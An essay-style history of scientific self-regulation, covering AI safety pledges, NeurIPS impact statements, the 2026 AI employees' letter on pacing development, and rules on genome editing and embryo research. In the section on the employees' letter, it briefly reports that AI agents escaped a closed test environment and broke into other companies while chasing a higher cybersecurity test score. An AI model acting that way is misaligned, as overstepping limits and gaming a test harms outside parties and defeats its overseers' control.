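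They also divided the problem into parts that computer scientists could work on. One was verification, which the 2009 panel had also wanted to improve. The others were validity, which means checking that the formal requirements are the right ones; security, which protects the system from attackers; and control, which lets people correct the system once it is running. Their example of a failure of validity is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again and again. A mathematical proof that the robot follows its instructions would not help, because the designer should have asked for a clean floor.

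Systems that improve themselves are harder to verify. A designer might want each version to prove that the next is reliable before the next takes over, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from proving in the obvious way that another system like itself is reliable.

After the conference, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which had organised it, and in July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Some of those researchers would probably have worked on something else without the grants, so this is better evidence of changed behaviour than the 8,000 signatures. But the signatories gave nothing up. Russell and colleagues suggested judging any future policy partly by whether anyone could verify and enforce compliance, and left the choice of policy to others.

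### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who attended, remembers three main groups: people from the technology industry, academic AI researchers like himself, and futurists. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls that when he sat down at a table, a woman he had not met immediately asked him when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. The academics disliked such speculation. People in the field had grown cautious after AI's "winters", periods when it had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much.

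This is one man's memory after almost ten years, but it helps explain why the principles are so general. The organisers kept only statements that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported, and ended up with 23. One says that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve themselves. A third advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because experts disagree about them. This third principle was a clear change from 2009, when AAAI's panel proposed telling the public how comfortable scientists felt.

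*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that several thousand AI researchers signed the Asilomar principles and that other groups published more than a dozen sets of their own. California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018 in a resolution with no legal force.

Nobody was responsible for enforcing the principles, and their wording would have made them hard to enforce. The text did not define "strict", for example, so a company that ran two safety tests on a self-improving system could claim to comply as easily as one that ran two hundred. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, whose laboratories went on to compete hard with each other. Sutskever later signed the employees' letter of 2026, which says that companies are under intense pressure not to slow down on their own, the situation that cooperation between rivals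 was supposed to prevent.

Conitzer's working group later tried to fill in what the principles left out. In October 2026, at an event held by FAR.AI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, organisers asked the group to list the conditions under which letting AI design its own successors would make sense. One person refused to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. Over two sessions, the others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from better protection against hacking to a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One participant, who Conitzer doesn't think was joking, wanted assurance that the AI would not send out space probes and take over most of the universe.

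He thinks the conditions differed so much because the members were imagining different futures. Some had in mind a stronger version of today's AI, and others expected machines that would run factories or think in ways people could never follow. The biologists of 1975 disagreed about how dangerous frog DNA was, but they all knew what an escape from a laboratory would look like, so they could match precautions to experiments.

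### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Unlike the Future of Life Institute, the organisers of an academic conference can reject a paper. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits.

Researchers often opted out of such requirements or treated them as a formality, according to several studies summarised in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025). Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all of the roughly 1,900 papers that NeurIPS accepted that year, and Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a sample of 300. Authors often dwelt on benefits and avoided discussing risks critically. Some may have done so on purpose, because they expected reviewers to judge what they wrote. Others worked on theory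 and could not easily foresee its uses, and many computer scientists said they had little training in ethics.

Even a superficial statement was a change. Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and a similar conference, all published before such statements were required. Fifteen per cent explained how the work met a need in society, and 1 per cent mentioned that it might do harm.

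In 2020, NeurIPS sent only 13 of its more than 9,000 submissions to specialist ethics reviewers. The organisers rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing risks more clearly or removing a troublesome dataset. But rejection is a real penalty in a field where careers depend on publication, and the Asilomar principles carried no comparable penalty.

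In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors now said whether they had discussed possible negative effects, and answering no did not automatically get a paper rejected. A checklist is quicker to complete and makes omissions easier to spot, but authors can fill it in with less thought.

Markus and colleagues also provide a rough test of whether AI research as a whole changed. They used software to classify 101,919 papers posted online between 2014 and 2024, and judged that 12 per cent were mainly about society or ethics. Attention to these subjects rose and fell over the period without a clear trend. If the NeurIPS requirement had greatly changed what researchers cared about, an increase might be visible after 2020. The test is weak, because many of the papers had nothing to do with NeurIPS and an author can take a risk seriously without making it the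 subject of a paper.

The same data show a clearer change in who writes about social and ethical matters. Teams of only computer scientists and engineers produced 49 per cent of the sentences on these matters in 2014 and 71 per cent in 2024. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from about 26 per cent to 4 per cent. Computer scientists may have taken on a responsibility they used to leave to others. The change also means that people in the field now do more of the work of assessing its effects, with less help from outside.

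Conferences review papers only after the research is finished. Stanford tried an earlier check, the Ethics and Society Review, which requires researchers to discuss a project's social risks before they can receive certain university grants. In a survey of people who went through it, 58 per cent said it had influenced their project's design. These were self-reports, and some respondents may have wanted to please the people who ran the scheme. But Stanford used funding as leverage, as the NIH had with recombinant DNA, and did so while researchers could still easily change their plans.

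### The AAAI panel of 2025

AAAI published the report of another presidential panel in March 2025, under its then president, Francesca Rossi of IBM. The members covered seventeen topics, including reasoning, safety and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental tasks. They also surveyed other researchers and printed the results beside their own views, so readers could see how far the field agreed, which they could not do in 2009.

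The survey drew 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. The main figures on AGI were:

| Opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Scaling up current approaches is unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI | 76% |
| Designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit matters more than pursuing AGI directly | 77% |
| If private companies develop AGI, it should be publicly owned | 82% |
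| Opposed to halting AGI research until people can fully control the results | 70% |

The respondents had chosen to take part, and relatively few of them worked at the companies building the most advanced systems, so the percentages may not represent the people whose decisions matter most. They do show that researchers could worry about AGI and still oppose a halt. The panel wrote that AI's ethical and safety risks were becoming more urgent and that the field lacked the technical and regulatory means to deal with them. It recommended research directions for each topic but proposed no limits for AAAI's members to follow.

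The scepticism in the first row of the table soon looked less convincing. By November 2026 Conitzer found it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say was beyond AI for the near future. This doesn't prove the majority wrong, since companies have done more than enlarge their 2025 systems, and the survey let respondents decide what counted as a current approach. But a AAAI panel has now published doubts about powerful AI shortly before rapid progress twice in less than twenty years.

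### Employees turn to the government

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

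They wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, although a CNN headline described them as calling for a slowdown.

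A security breach had just made the danger easier to imagine. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

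The signatories were a small minority of their companies' staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a rough count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. It found that 546 people at Anthropic had signed, or about 10 per cent of its employees, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and DeepMind. Senior people seem to have signed at a much higher rate. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text, which made it partly a company position as well as an employees' petition.

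Some people outside the companies thought the wording was too soft. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believes advanced AI could kill everyone, objected that "emerging risks" could refer to today's hacking incidents or to the replacement of humanity. The blogger agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate and defends it, arguing that more explicit wording would have drawn fewer signatures. The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 made a similar choice when they kept their list of experiments short.

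### Why they did not simply agree among themselves

Researchers who review their own field usually end by telling one another what to do. The 2026 signatories instead said they could not do what might be needed, and asked for government help to make it possible. The biologists had also turned to a government agency, but only after pausing their own experiments.

An AI company that paused for seven months, as the biologists did, might lose its customers to a rival. The biologists had less to lose, and their pause was easier to check because anyone who broke it would have had to hide the results. An AI company could not see what a rival was training in private.

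AI workers had successfully pressured particular institutions before. Belfield describes how 50 researchers boycotted a South Korean university in 2018 over a suspected autonomous weapons project, and the university soon said it would not work on such weapons. That year about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. Two months later, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

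Belfield attributes such successes partly to a shared culture and partly to the scarcity of AI specialists, whom employers needed to keep. But in February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons, less than seven years after making it. Two employees had warned in 2018 that opposing one project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". If AI systems take over more of the research, as the specialists fear, the specialists may also become easier to replace and have less power to object.

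Pressure inside one company also does not restrain its rivals. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are...*, reports that experts think the companies want the government to verify any slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules. Many people compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even though both would be better off if neither did. At the FAR.AI event, some participants told Conitzer that the comparison was inaccurate. Whether it is accurate affects which tools a government would need.

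The table gives invented scores for one company in two versions of the problem. A higher score is better.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | If winning the race is dangerous too |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies slow down | 3 | 4 |
| Your company races and its rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Your company slows down and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company scores more by racing whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). Racing is still the better choice for a company that knows its rival has slowed down, so an agreement needs penalties. In the other version, a company that races alone may lose control of what it builds, so it would rather slow down if it can be sure its rival is doing the same. Reliable inspection might then be enough.

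Governments can inspect companies and impose penalties. They can also negotiate with other governments and protect companies from competition laws that might forbid rivals to agree on a slower pace, a problem that one signatory at OpenAI raised. But a petition achieves nothing if the government ignores it. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another AI company, signed the letter but wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

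### The official response

The White House seems not to have replied to the letter directly. In the two months before the letter, according to Nolan, it had already used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. But it had published few rules for such decisions, and delaying a release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one.

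Tucker (2026) reported on 5 August that members of Congress were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws answered the request by calling on the companies themselves to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, according to a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Later that month, a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to act before "true catastrophes occur", as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Congress had passed no law on the subject by early December.

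President Trump had largely dismissed such worries as fearmongering (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*). On 29 September he and the leaders of several AI companies, including Amodei, signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. The signatories left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

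The employees had asked the state for help because the companies could not restrain themselves alone, but the president praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The accord does add an outside auditor, which the 2017 principles lacked, and a bad report might embarrass a company into changing something. But Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to, so the accord may require little beyond what they would have done anyway. The reported terms include no way to slow several companies down together.

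The letter's signatories had also wanted an international effort. In the week before the accord, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for dealing with incidents involving AI. Such a channel could help if a system escaped across a border, but it is much less than an agreement about pace. Trump said he had not wanted even that: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

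## Human genome editing and the stem cell society's guidelines

Biologists' norm against creating genetically edited babies was clearer than the Asilomar AI Principles, which were too vague for anyone to break openly. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm within three years. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) told scientists not to grow a human embryo in a dish for more than 14 days, which nobody could do when it issued the rule. The society dropped the prohibition five years after laboratories came close to that limit.

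### From Napa to the first summit

Heritable editing, also called germline editing, changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm. The resulting child carries the change in every cell and can pass it on. Editing a patient's blood cells to treat sickle-cell disease, by contrast, does not change the DNA that the patient's children inherit. Both kinds of editing became much easier after 2012, when biologists adapted a defence that bacteria use against viruses into a cheap tool called CRISPR-Cas9. The researcher supplies a short guide molecule that matches the chosen stretch of DNA, and an enzyme cuts the DNA there.

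Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, met a small group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists in Napa, California, on 24 January 2015. Paul Berg and David Baltimore attended, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *IGI Bioethics Forum Addresses Concerns About CRISPR Research*. Baltimore said in Caltech's *Urging Caution During Genomic Revolution* that he was most concerned about the possibility of altering the human germ line. He and Berg had kept that subject off the agenda in 1975 because they believed such meetings suited technical questions.

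The Napa group, all from the United States, wanted scientists to strongly discourage any attempt to make edited babies, even in countries that allowed it, while research and public discussion continued. Several people who co-wrote the resulting article had founded or advised gene-editing companies. That probably made them more cautious about embryos, because a scandal over a child harmed by editing could have turned the public against ordinary gene therapy too. In March 2015, the month the article appeared, the ISSCR went further and called for a moratorium on clinical use.

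The science academies of the United States, Britain and China then held a summit in Washington in December. Baltimore chaired the twelve-member organising committee, which included Berg, Doudna, two scientists from Chinese institutions and two bioethics specialists. Its closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), encouraged laboratory research on edited embryos as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. The committee called any clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use, and it also required regulatory oversight of any such use.

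The safety problems were serious. The enzyme may cut DNA in the wrong place. It may also edit only some of an embryo's cells, which biologists call mosaicism, so a clinic that tests a few cells learns little about the rest. A harmful change could spread to later generations and would be hard to remove.

Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* reported that Baltimore made clear the committee had chosen not to use the words "ban" or "moratorium". The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had listed particular experiments and asked for a conference within months. The 2015 committee set no date and gave no test for either of its main conditions. It did not specify how rare stray mutations had to be, or who would certify that society agreed. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* called the conclusion "inconclusive".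 The committee did ask the academies to create a permanent international forum and to revisit the question regularly.

### How He Jiankui read the guidance

In a longer report published in February 2017, a committee of the US academies concluded that trials of heritable editing might one day be permissible to prevent a serious disease, if the parents had no reasonable alternative and regulators kept strict control. The committee called for continuing public participation but did not repeat the summit's demand for broad consensus before a first trial.

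He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, seems to have read this as permission. His team applied for ethical approval the next month and treated the report as an endorsement of embryo editing for serious disease. He later wrote his own ethical principles, which a journal published just as his experiment came to light and then retracted.

The experiment failed the American criteria even on a generous reading. He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. The embryos had no disease to prevent, and clinics could already protect them from the father's infection by washing the sperm. People can also avoid HIV later in life without gene editing. Some people naturally carry a version of CCR5 that protects them, but He's edits did not reproduce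 it. According to his own data, one of the resulting twin girls still had a normal copy of the gene, so the editing probably gave her little protection.

Still, the guidance made his mistake easier. A scientist told that a step was irresponsible until certain conditions were met could persuade himself that he had met them, and nobody had the job of telling him he hadn't.

Some scientists abroad knew of He Jiankui's plans. Matthew Porteus of Stanford heard about them from He in early 2018 and, by his own account, told him they were reckless. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email that April. Mello replied that He was risking the child's health and said he would rather not be kept informed. Stanford later reviewed the dealings of Porteus and two colleagues with He and cleared all three of misconduct.

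Neither Porteus nor Mello made the matter public. Robert Pollack's private objection in 1971 had worked because Berg changed his mind, but He Jiankui did not change his. The 2015 statement had not named anyone else for people in Mello's position to contact.

### What punished him

Journalists broke the story on 25 November 2018. Three days later, He Jiankui claimed at the second international summit, in Hong Kong, that he had edited the genomes of the twins, Lulu and Nana. *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) retells the episode. Baltimore told the summit that scientists had failed to regulate themselves.

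The summit's organisers condemned the procedure as irresponsible and contrary to international norms. Their closing text, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), referred to the 2015 position but also called for a rigorous path towards future trials. George Daley of Harvard Medical School, a member of the 2015 committee who thought prohibition had clearly been right three years earlier, also discussed routes to clinical use in his talk. Planning such a route may have been sensible, since scientists were learning to edit more accurately, but it was an odd response to a man who had apparently taken an earlier description of the route as permission.

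Chinese courts imposed the real penalty. He Jiankui served three years in prison for "illegal medical practices", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. The charge essentially meant practising medicine without a licence. The court in Shenzhen also fined him 3 million yuan and convicted two colleagues. China's health ministry had forbidden the reproductive use of edited embryos since 2003, but its rules carried no criminal penalty. In 2021, China added an article to its criminal code under which implanting an edited embryo can lead to up to seven years in prison.

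The scientific norm had some force of its own. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and the journals he approached turned down his paper. Both penalized a scientist who wanted fame, but only after the twins were born.

### Calls for a moratorium, refused and renewed

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for the moratorium that the summits had avoided. Berg and three other members of the 2015 committee signed. BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing* quotes their central request, that nations "voluntarily commit to not approve" clinical use unless certain conditions are met. The group suggested no clinical use anywhere for an initial period of perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, and judged that its own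 society broadly agreed.

This plan set out who would decide and how long everyone would wait, which were among the questions left open in 2015. Baltimore and Doudna did not sign it. Baltimore disliked setting fixed rules while the science was moving so fast, and Doudna argued later that year that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that regulation had to replace them.

The academies did not adopt the plan either. In 2020, a commission that the US academies had set up with the Royal Society described how a first use of embryo editing might responsibly proceed, for couples with almost no other chance of having a healthy child who was genetically their own. It concluded that nobody could yet edit embryos reliably enough.

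The World Health Organization (WHO) had meanwhile accepted its advisers' view that clinical use was "irresponsible at this time", according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Joins Consensus Against Germline Gene Editing*. In 2021 the same advisers proposed a way to report suspected illegal or unsafe experiments, something Mello and Porteus had lacked. A third summit, in London in 2023, still found heritable editing unacceptable.

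Three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy renewed the call on 27 May 2025, this time for a ten-year moratorium: the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include biotechnology companies. They had met scientists, bioethicists and religious figures in Washington that March, according to the Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They argued that there was too little evidence of safety, that parents would need the technique in few cases when other treatments were advancing, and that there was no global agreement on the ethics (ISCT, 2025).

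Most of the societies' members treat patients who have already been born, so they give up little by supporting the pause, and it protects the reputation of their own therapies. Their reasons may still be right, but their compliance is limited evidence of the pause's effect. The people who want to edit embryos mostly work elsewhere. Some may also take the fixed term as a promise that the practice will become acceptable in 2035.

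### The companies

Several start-ups announced an interest in embryo editing in 2025. Lucas Harrington, a founder of Preventive in San Francisco, told NPR (2025) that the field had been "burying our head in the sand" because the subject was controversial, even though the tools had changed dramatically in a decade. Preventive had raised about $30 million, and Sam Altman of OpenAI was among its early investors, according to Particle.news' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive*.

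That November, the three organisations repeated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), rejecting the claim that "the technology is ready". Two of the companies soon closed. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics closed abruptly after naming its scientific advisers. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict, so the call for a moratorium can't have contributed much to them.

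Cathy Tie, who had co-founded Manhattan Genomics, went on to start Origin Genomics in New York. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that in September 2026 the company was using cells to test its method for repairing defective genes. Preventive was also still operating. Undark (2026) describes a conference at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, as another sign of the commercial push.

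Both sides could cite scientific evidence. In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) described new experiments on human zygotes, embryos at the single-cell stage. Researchers have increasingly turned to base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA without cutting both strands and so avoids some of the damage that CRISPR-Cas9 can cause. But a news report listed by ISCT that month said the edits in embryos had fixed some mutations and created others. In August, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the case for waiting ten more years.

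Laboratory work of this kind doesn't violate the norm, because the 2015 committee wanted research on editing embryos to proceed. The companies say they are studying whether editing can be safe, which was the committee's first condition. If one of them believes it has shown this, the norm will be tested, because nobody has worked out how to tell whether the second condition, broad agreement, has been met.

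In most places, the law would stop the companies before the norm did. Since December 2015, a clause that the US Congress renews each year has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves a deliberately edited embryo. In 2020, Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist on the 2015 committee, and her colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that explicitly allowed it. No scientist has publicly shown evidence of another edited baby since He's experiment. The norm has therefore outlasted its first violation, but these laws make it hard to tell how much of that is due to scientists' own restraint.

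### How the stem cell society writes its rules

Leonard Zon, a stem cell biologist, started the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) in the early 2000s, when several countries were arguing over how to regulate stem cells taken from human embryos (*100 plus years of stem cell research*). The society says it now has nearly 5,000 members in more than 80 countries. Its guidelines, first issued in 2006, filled a gap, especially in the United States, where Congress has since 1996 banned federal money for research that destroys embryos. Because of the ban, the NIH could not make good conduct a condition of funding, as it had with recombinant DNA.

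The society revises the guidelines about every five years. For the 2021 edition, a working group of eleven spent 14 months on embryo research. A larger task force, the society's ethics committee and board, and invited experts in regulation and ethics all examined the group's draft before it went to outside peer reviewers, and the board gave final approval in December 2020 (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021, *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*). This was much more checking than the Asilomar statement received in one night and one morning, but scientists in the field still held most of the seats.

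The guidelines sort experiments into categories. "Embryo models" are structures grown from stem cells that imitate parts or stages of an embryo. The last column gives the changes that a second working group proposed in 2025.

| Category | Treatment | Example in 2021 | Change proposed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Exempt from specialised review | Routine work with stem cell lines | Add flat, two-dimensional models |
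| 1B | Reported, but not normally reviewed | Simpler embryo models | Remove embryo models |
| 2 | Needs approval from a specialised committee | Growing embryos for up to 14 days; models of a whole embryo | Add all organised three-dimensional models |
| 3A | Not currently permitted | Placing an edited embryo in a uterus | None |
| 3B | Prohibited | Placing an embryo model in a uterus | Add growing a model in an artificial system until it could survive |

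A biologist who wants to make a three-dimensional embryo model first asks a committee at the university or hospital to approve it. The committee uses the guidelines' categories to decide how closely to review the work. Funders can write the guidelines into the terms of a grant, and some journals ask authors to confirm that they followed them. To make compliance easier to check, the 2025 working group recommended that grant proposals and papers, including preprints, state which category the work belongs to.

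The society can't punish anyone who ignores its guidelines, but governments sometimes make them binding. France has adapted the society's recommendations on embryo models into national rules, and advisers in Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain have made related proposals, according to *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (2026). Elsewhere, a private laboratory that doesn't need a grant or a publication could probably ignore the recommendations.

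### The 14-day limit

The 14-day limit is older than the society. A British committee of inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future head-to-tail axis, appears around day 14. The nervous system has not yet begun to form, and after this point an embryo can no longer split into twins. Clark and Brivanlou's group calls the choice of day somewhat arbitrary but sees it as a workable compromise between people with very different beliefs about the moral status of embryos.

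For decades the 14-day limit didn't restrict research, because embryos in a dish died after about a week. In May 2016 the ISSCR put culturing embryos beyond 14 days on its prohibited list. That same month two teams reported growing embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopping because of the limit, as *The change of definitions in a multidisciplinary landscape* recounts. Ali Brivanlou of Rockefeller University, who led one of the teams, later joined the working group that reconsidered the limit.

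Most of that group wanted to extend the 14-day limit. Some members preferred to wait, pointing out that scientists had only just become able to study the second week of development and still had much to learn about it. They also thought scientists should tell the public what the original limit had achieved before asking for a new one. Those who favored an extension stressed how little anyone knew about the third and fourth weeks. Monkey embryos had already survived in culture for up to 21 days, so the experiments seemed feasible.

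The 2016 guidelines prohibited growing embryos past 14 days. The whole group eventually agreed to drop this limit without setting another. Under the 2021 guidelines, a specialised committee may consider requests to grow embryos for longer, but only where the law allows it and public discussion has shown broad support. The committee must then decide whether the purpose justifies the extra time, and keep the number of embryos to a minimum.

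*Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines* describes the change as withdrawing endorsement from an international standard. The change had no direct effect in Britain, where only Parliament could amend the law, as BioNews' *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines* noted at the time. It mattered more where no law set a limit and local committees relied on the society's list.

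### Tighter rules for embryo models

The society moved in the other direction on embryo models. In 2021 it had distinguished "integrated" models, which contain both the embryo's own cells and the tissues that would form the placenta and yolk sac, from "non-integrated" ones, which lack some of these. It required full review only for integrated models because it thought only they might develop much further.

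Laboratory results soon undermined the distinction. Some models without placental tissue still organised themselves in complex ways, and researchers could replace the missing tissue's chemical signals by adding substances to the dish. Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025) admit in *Stem cell-based embryo models* that the science moved faster than expected. The working group rejected the distinction, citing a British code of practice that had already done so (BioNews' *Expanded oversight of embryo model research recommended*).

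The society adopted the main changes in August 2025. Every three-dimensional model now needs oversight, a clear scientific purpose and a defined end point. The society also banned growing a model outside the body to the point where it might survive, after commercial groups had raised the possibility. These steps made work harder for the society's members. However, extra review is a much smaller burden than giving up an experiment, and nobody could yet grow a model to the banned stage.

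Lewis and Holm (2026) point out in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines* that the guidelines still leave a gap. If a team splits the steps towards a complete model across several projects, each project may look too simple for specialised review, and the committee may not see the combined work until late. They also find the boundary between embryo models and other three-dimensional tissue unclear.

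A court or regulator that takes a different view can also undermine self-regulation. In Australia, officials interpreted the existing embryo law as covering some embryo models, which effectively halted the research, according to PoliticsHome. The article calls on the British government to create a separate legal category for the models before something similar happens in Britain.

### Learning or retreat?

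On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, recommended raising Britain's legal limit from 14 to 30 days. Each project that goes beyond day 14 would have to justify its own time limit, which the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) would enforce through the research licence. The HFEA had already asked for a longer limit. Parliament has not changed the law, so the 14-day limit still applies.

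In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, thinks the history suggests a retreat. The limit hardly restricted anyone when Britain agreed to it, and when growing embryos for longer began to look feasible, scientists asked for more time. Smajdor wonders whether the limit was ever more than a "pragmatic symbol" of what the public would accept. She adds that the people who tell the public about the benefits are those who would gain most from the change, and that past promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated.

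Norah Fogarty, who studies embryos at King's College London, agrees that society rather than science must settle the question. But she argues that researchers can't study how certain congenital conditions and miscarriages begin without seeing the stages at which they arise. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute makes a similar argument about the weeks when organs such as the heart form. He led the stem cell society's 2021 guideline revision, so he is defending a direction he helped to set.

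The 14-day limit on embryo research has always balanced respect for embryos against the value of research. In 1984, banning day-15 experiments prevented no research, because nobody could do them. The ban may now delay treatments, so people who accepted the old balance can reasonably reconsider it. This is a better argument for relaxing the limit than simply wanting the data.

The comparison with recombinant DNA supports Smajdor, however. The NIH relaxed its rules because new evidence suggested the danger was smaller than feared. No experiment can show that a 16-day embryo matters less morally than people thought. Scientists can learn that a limit now holds back more useful research, but they made the bargain with the public and can't revise it on their own. The ISSCR recognised this by requiring local public support, yet it removed the prohibition before asking for a public conversation.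 *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025) credits the limit's clarity and stability with fostering public trust, and the society replaced that limit with case-by-case judgement.

The Nuffield Council consulted the public first, including at a citizens' summit of 110 people, and then proposed another fixed limit. That looks more like learning. A sceptic could reply that few if any laboratories can reach day 30 yet, so the new limit may repeat the old one's history.

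The society's 2021 edition also softened its position on edited babies, moving heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025) reports that some people argued such revisions prepared the way for heritable editing. The new label covers two objections, that the method is unsafe and that the ethical questions remain open, and better experiments could remove only the first. The 2025 update revised only the sections on embryo models (ISSCR (2025)), so the label did not change, and that version was still current in November 2026.

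## Two later pauses in biology: bird flu and mirror life

The stem cell society still writes its own guidelines, but influenza researchers have lost most of their say over what research they can do with US public money. In January 2012 they paused some of their experiments, and a year later they declared the pause over before the US government had decided how to oversee the work. By July 2026 the government had barred federal funding for a broad class of such research. The same policy bars funding for mirror organisms, which nobody can make yet and which a group of biologists warned against in December 2024.

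### The flu researchers stop

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread from person to person. Two laboratories then made versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They wanted to learn whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals and perhaps cause a human pandemic. The NIH helped pay for both projects.

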